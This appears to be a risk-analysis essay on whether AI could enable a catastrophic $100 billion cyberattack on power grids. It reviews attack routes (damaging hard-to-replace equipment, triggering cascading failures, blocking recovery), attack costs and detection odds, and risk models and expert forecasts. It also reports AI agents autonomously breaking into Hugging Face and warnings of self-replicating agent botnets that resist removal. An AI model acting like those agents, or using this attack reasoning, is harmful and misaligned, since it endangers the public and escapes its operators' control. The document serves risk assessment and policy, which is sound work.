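GovAI examined two ways to cause the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or they could start a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering. GovAI found no single technical problem that would prevent either. The main obstacle is organisational, because attackers would need many different skills and would have to use them together against dozens or hundreds of targets.

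In the Lloyd's scenario, the attackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective devices save the generators at 57% of the infected control rooms. A few companies notice unusual network traffic and clean their machines without warning anyone else. If one of them had shared what it found, the whole operation might have failed.

Large teams of AI agents could remove part of this obstacle by doing the work of hundreds of skilled people. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without a human organiser, but they all attacked one company and did not need to act at the same moment. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Google and Anthropic have described new cases of criminals and state hackers automating attacks with groups of agents.

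The cost of computing would not prevent an attack on this scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run against AISI's hardened office network cost $168. At that price, 100 attempts on each of 100 companies would cost about $1.7 million, which many criminal groups could afford. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that expensive AI may favour attackers, because an attacker can concentrate on a small part of what defenders have to protect. This advantage is smaller if the attacker has to break into a hundred companies rather than one.

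Speed may help attackers more than numbers. Suppose defenders have a one in a thousand chance each day of discovering any given break-in. If attackers needed the 19 months that preparations in Ukraine took, they would have practically no chance of keeping all 100 break-ins secret. If AI cut the preparation to a week, they would have about a 50% chance.

That calculation assumes AI can learn how to disrupt each site in a week, and there is little evidence that it can. The attackers would also have to predict how a whole region's grid would respond, with no chance to rehearse. If all the agents run on the same model, they may leave similar traces, so that finding one agent helps defenders find the rest.

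To keep the grid from recovering, an AI that doesn't replicate must send commands from its operator's machines for as long as the attack lasts, and defenders can look for that traffic and block it. AI has probably removed much of the need for a large staff, but the attackers would still have to understand the equipment and keep the attack going for days.

### Who would carry it out?

GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack. If so, better AI would add little to their abilities, and the risk would depend more on whether they wanted to attack. Outside a war, fear of retaliation or escalation gives them a strong reason not to.

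The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario limit their plan partly to avoid "all out war" with the United States, but the damage still reaches $243 billion. A government could also misjudge how much its victim would tolerate. The threat of retaliation is weaker, too, if the attacker expects to stay anonymous, as the scenario's attackers do. In its 2017 memo, the Council on Foreign Relations considered several plausible reasons for attacking the American grid short of open conflict, including to discredit the government. It also raised the possibility that criminals would buy the tools for an enormous ransom attack.

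Less skilled attackers have less to fear from retaliation, and AI could help them more. GovAI responds that an AI able to guide them through a $100 billion attack on the grid would probably be more dangerous in other fields. It therefore considers this scenario a poor trigger for expensive safeguards specific to it, and suggests that a $10 billion threshold may be more useful to AI developers.

This is a sensible way to set priorities if the same safeguards also work against the other dangers, but it doesn't make an attack on the grid less likely. A developer that concentrated on the risk of biological weapons, for example, might block questions about viruses and leave its agents free to explore industrial networks. GovAI's analysis is also about people misusing AI, and fear of retaliation would not prevent an accident caused by a faulty model that hundreds of utilities had installed.

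### SaferAI's model of how AI changes the risk

A more formal approach is to estimate how much AI increases the harm from each kind of attack. Murray (of the research organisation SaferAI), Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Two of the scenarios are attacks on power grids, one affecting about 500,000 customers and the other about 1 million.

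For each scenario, the expected damage in a year is

N × f × p × D

where N is the number of groups that try the attack, f is how often each one tries in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues first estimated these numbers without AI, using past cases and reports on known hackers. They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

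Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's range to produce a range for the total.

AI available in 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was even larger for an AI that could reliably do every task in both tests, a level the leading models of late 2026 have probably approached or passed. No single factor explained most of the increase, but small effects multiply. If AI raised each of the four numbers by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

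Because the four numbers are multiplied together, the result would be 81 times too high if each were three times too high. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The simulated experts usually predicted a smaller effect from AI than the human experts did, and were more certain about it. This difference matters because the simulated experts supplied the estimates for most of the scenarios, and their greater certainty doesn't make them more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

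The grid scenarios are also far smaller than a catastrophe. At 2.5 people per customer, an outage affecting 1 million customers would have to last 280 days to reach 700 million person-days. The model is therefore useful for judging whether AI makes regional blackouts more likely, but much less useful for judging the risk of a blackout across half a continent, because coordinating many such attacks could be much harder than carrying out one.

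### Expert estimates of the probability

Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For the category that includes cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21% if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. The higher estimate is equivalent to a little under 5% a year. More experts named this category among their three greatest concerns than any other.

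The 21% covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons as well as attacks on a grid, so it is not the probability of a catastrophic grid attack. It includes only harm by people who use AI deliberately. An AI that attacked on its own would belong under "dangerous capabilities", which the experts put at 21.5%. Neither category separates AI that can replicate itself from AI that can't.

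The $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly easy to reach, and at least one expert counted the yearly losses that cyberattacks already cause towards it. By that count, AI-assisted fraud and extortion costing just over $20 billion a year would qualify as a catastrophe after five years, even if they caused no power cuts.

The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with practical measures in place, perhaps because they hesitated to give very low numbers or interpreted "catastrophe" loosely. The 95% interval around the 21%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, covers only the uncertainty in the panel's average, so it doesn't account for either problem. Saeri and colleagues also mention tournaments in which forecasters gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths.

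*Business Blackout* gives a probability for something much closer to a grid attack. It describes its scenario as improbable but within the one-in-200-year level of risk that insurers must be able to survive, which would mean a chance of at least 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% over five years.

The evidence for this figure is weak. The Lloyd's appendix uses data on 1,102 American power cuts between 2002 and 2014, many of them caused by storms, to estimate that an outage as large as the extreme version of the scenario should occur more than once a century. But the largest entry in the data lists a July 2012 thunderstorm as removing 330,000 megawatts from one region, which is far more than the 194,000 megawatts the appendix gives as peak demand for that region and its neighbour combined. Even accurate records of storms would not show how often somebody would attack.

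For *The Big One* (2026), Axios asked seven former cybersecurity officials and other experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several pointed to weaknesses in utilities. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, considers an attack on an unprecedented scale certain, perhaps within one to five years, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. He may well be right, but the largest known blackout from a cyberattack lasted six hours, so an attack could be unprecedented and still be thousands of times too small to be a catastrophe.

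The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* argues that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure without human help could threaten harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons. A blackout lasting months would cause that much harm, but one lasting a week would probably kill thousands of people, far fewer than a nuclear weapon could kill in a large city.

Johansmeyer (2025) is more sceptical and finds no significant civil unrest in the past blackouts he compares, whereas the Lloyd's scenario includes riots and worsening looting. Blackouts can lead to unrest, as in New York in July 1977, when people looted more than 1,600 shops, but they do not normally do so.

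These estimates don't support any precise probability for a catastrophic attack by a non-replicating AI. The Delphi figure is too high for this purpose because it includes many other events. The historical record suggests a low figure, but that record comes mostly from years when AI could not carry out such an attack.

### Dario Amodei's warning about the internet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a large number of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

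Amodei argued that a group as misaligned as the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He added that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. Franzen reports that Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's three-part plan for slowing down, without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should control its pace.

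Many security specialists thought the prediction went too far. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to attack. Its millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different software. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that a takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and that it was unclear what "take over" would mean.

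Another objection is that AI agents need expensive chips, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run because its software is small. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute described two constraints that have never applied to botnets. Attackers who use a commercial model depend on a company that can watch them and cut them off, while those who use an open-weight model must pay for the computing themselves.

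Anthropic answered part of this objection on 12 October. It said that AI models could be able to replicate themselves across the internet by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and might break into data centres to get more computing power. In one experiment, it ran a small Google model across 15 cheap Android television boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. The models could replicate across a simplified test network, though models of this size had trouble completing the whole process reliably. Some experts accused Anthropic of exaggerating, as companies often do about their own products.

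The critics are probably right that an attack would not reach the "entire internet", because an attack that works on one kind of router may fail on another. But Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that a larger version of the Hugging Face incident "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to break into only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect.

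Amodei's 6-to-12-month period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. He was also predicting what such a group could do, not how likely it is to do it.

Amodei and Anthropic warn mostly about agents that spread to other people's machines and resist removal, which is a different danger from the one a non-replicating AI poses. An AI that stays on its operator's servers could still build an ordinary botnet out of simple malware, and somebody else might take over that botnet after the operator switched the AI off.

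### Do ordinary attacks matter more?

Some specialists think talk of a single enormous attack distracts from attacks that are already happening. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that attackers with AI agents will try to maximize profit across many different victims rather than damage to one important target. Such an attacker can profit even if almost every attempt fails. If each attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand earns $5,000, a million attempts cost $1 million and bring in $5 million.

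This kind of crime doesn't require the coordination that GovAI considers the main obstacle to a catastrophic blackout. The victims have different weaknesses, the attacks don't have to happen at the same time, and the attackers don't have to understand a power grid. AI is therefore likely to increase ordinary crime sooner and more reliably than it makes a continental blackout possible.

Ordinary cyberattacks also cost more at present than the expected annual cost of a catastrophic one. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year. A $100 billion blackout with a 1% chance of happening each year would have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. At the same probability, a $1 trillion blackout, as in the extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario, would have an expected cost of $10 billion a year.

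A financial loss does more harm when it hits one region in a single week than when it is spread across many places and a longer time. Companies can insure against theft, and fraud victims can still buy food and call an ambulance, which people may be unable to do in a long blackout. A week-long blackout could also kill thousands of people, so governments have good reason to spend more on preventing one than its expected financial cost would justify.

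The two dangers also overlap more than this comparison implies. Some of the former officials Axios consulted thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one large one if they erased data or shut down companies on an unprecedented scale. Ten attacks that each cost $10 billion would together reach GovAI's threshold, even if none of them blacked out half a continent. They would probably be easier to survive if they came months apart, because repair crews and spare equipment could move from one to the next.

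Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, said in March 2026 that the American grid was becoming more exposed as it expanded to supply AI (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). The grid had not yet had a large-scale breach. Many defences against such a breach would also reduce ordinary cybercrime, because both often begin with someone hacking into an office network. Black-start stations and spare transformers don't prevent fraud, so the case for paying for them depends much more on the likelihood of a very large blackout from any cause.
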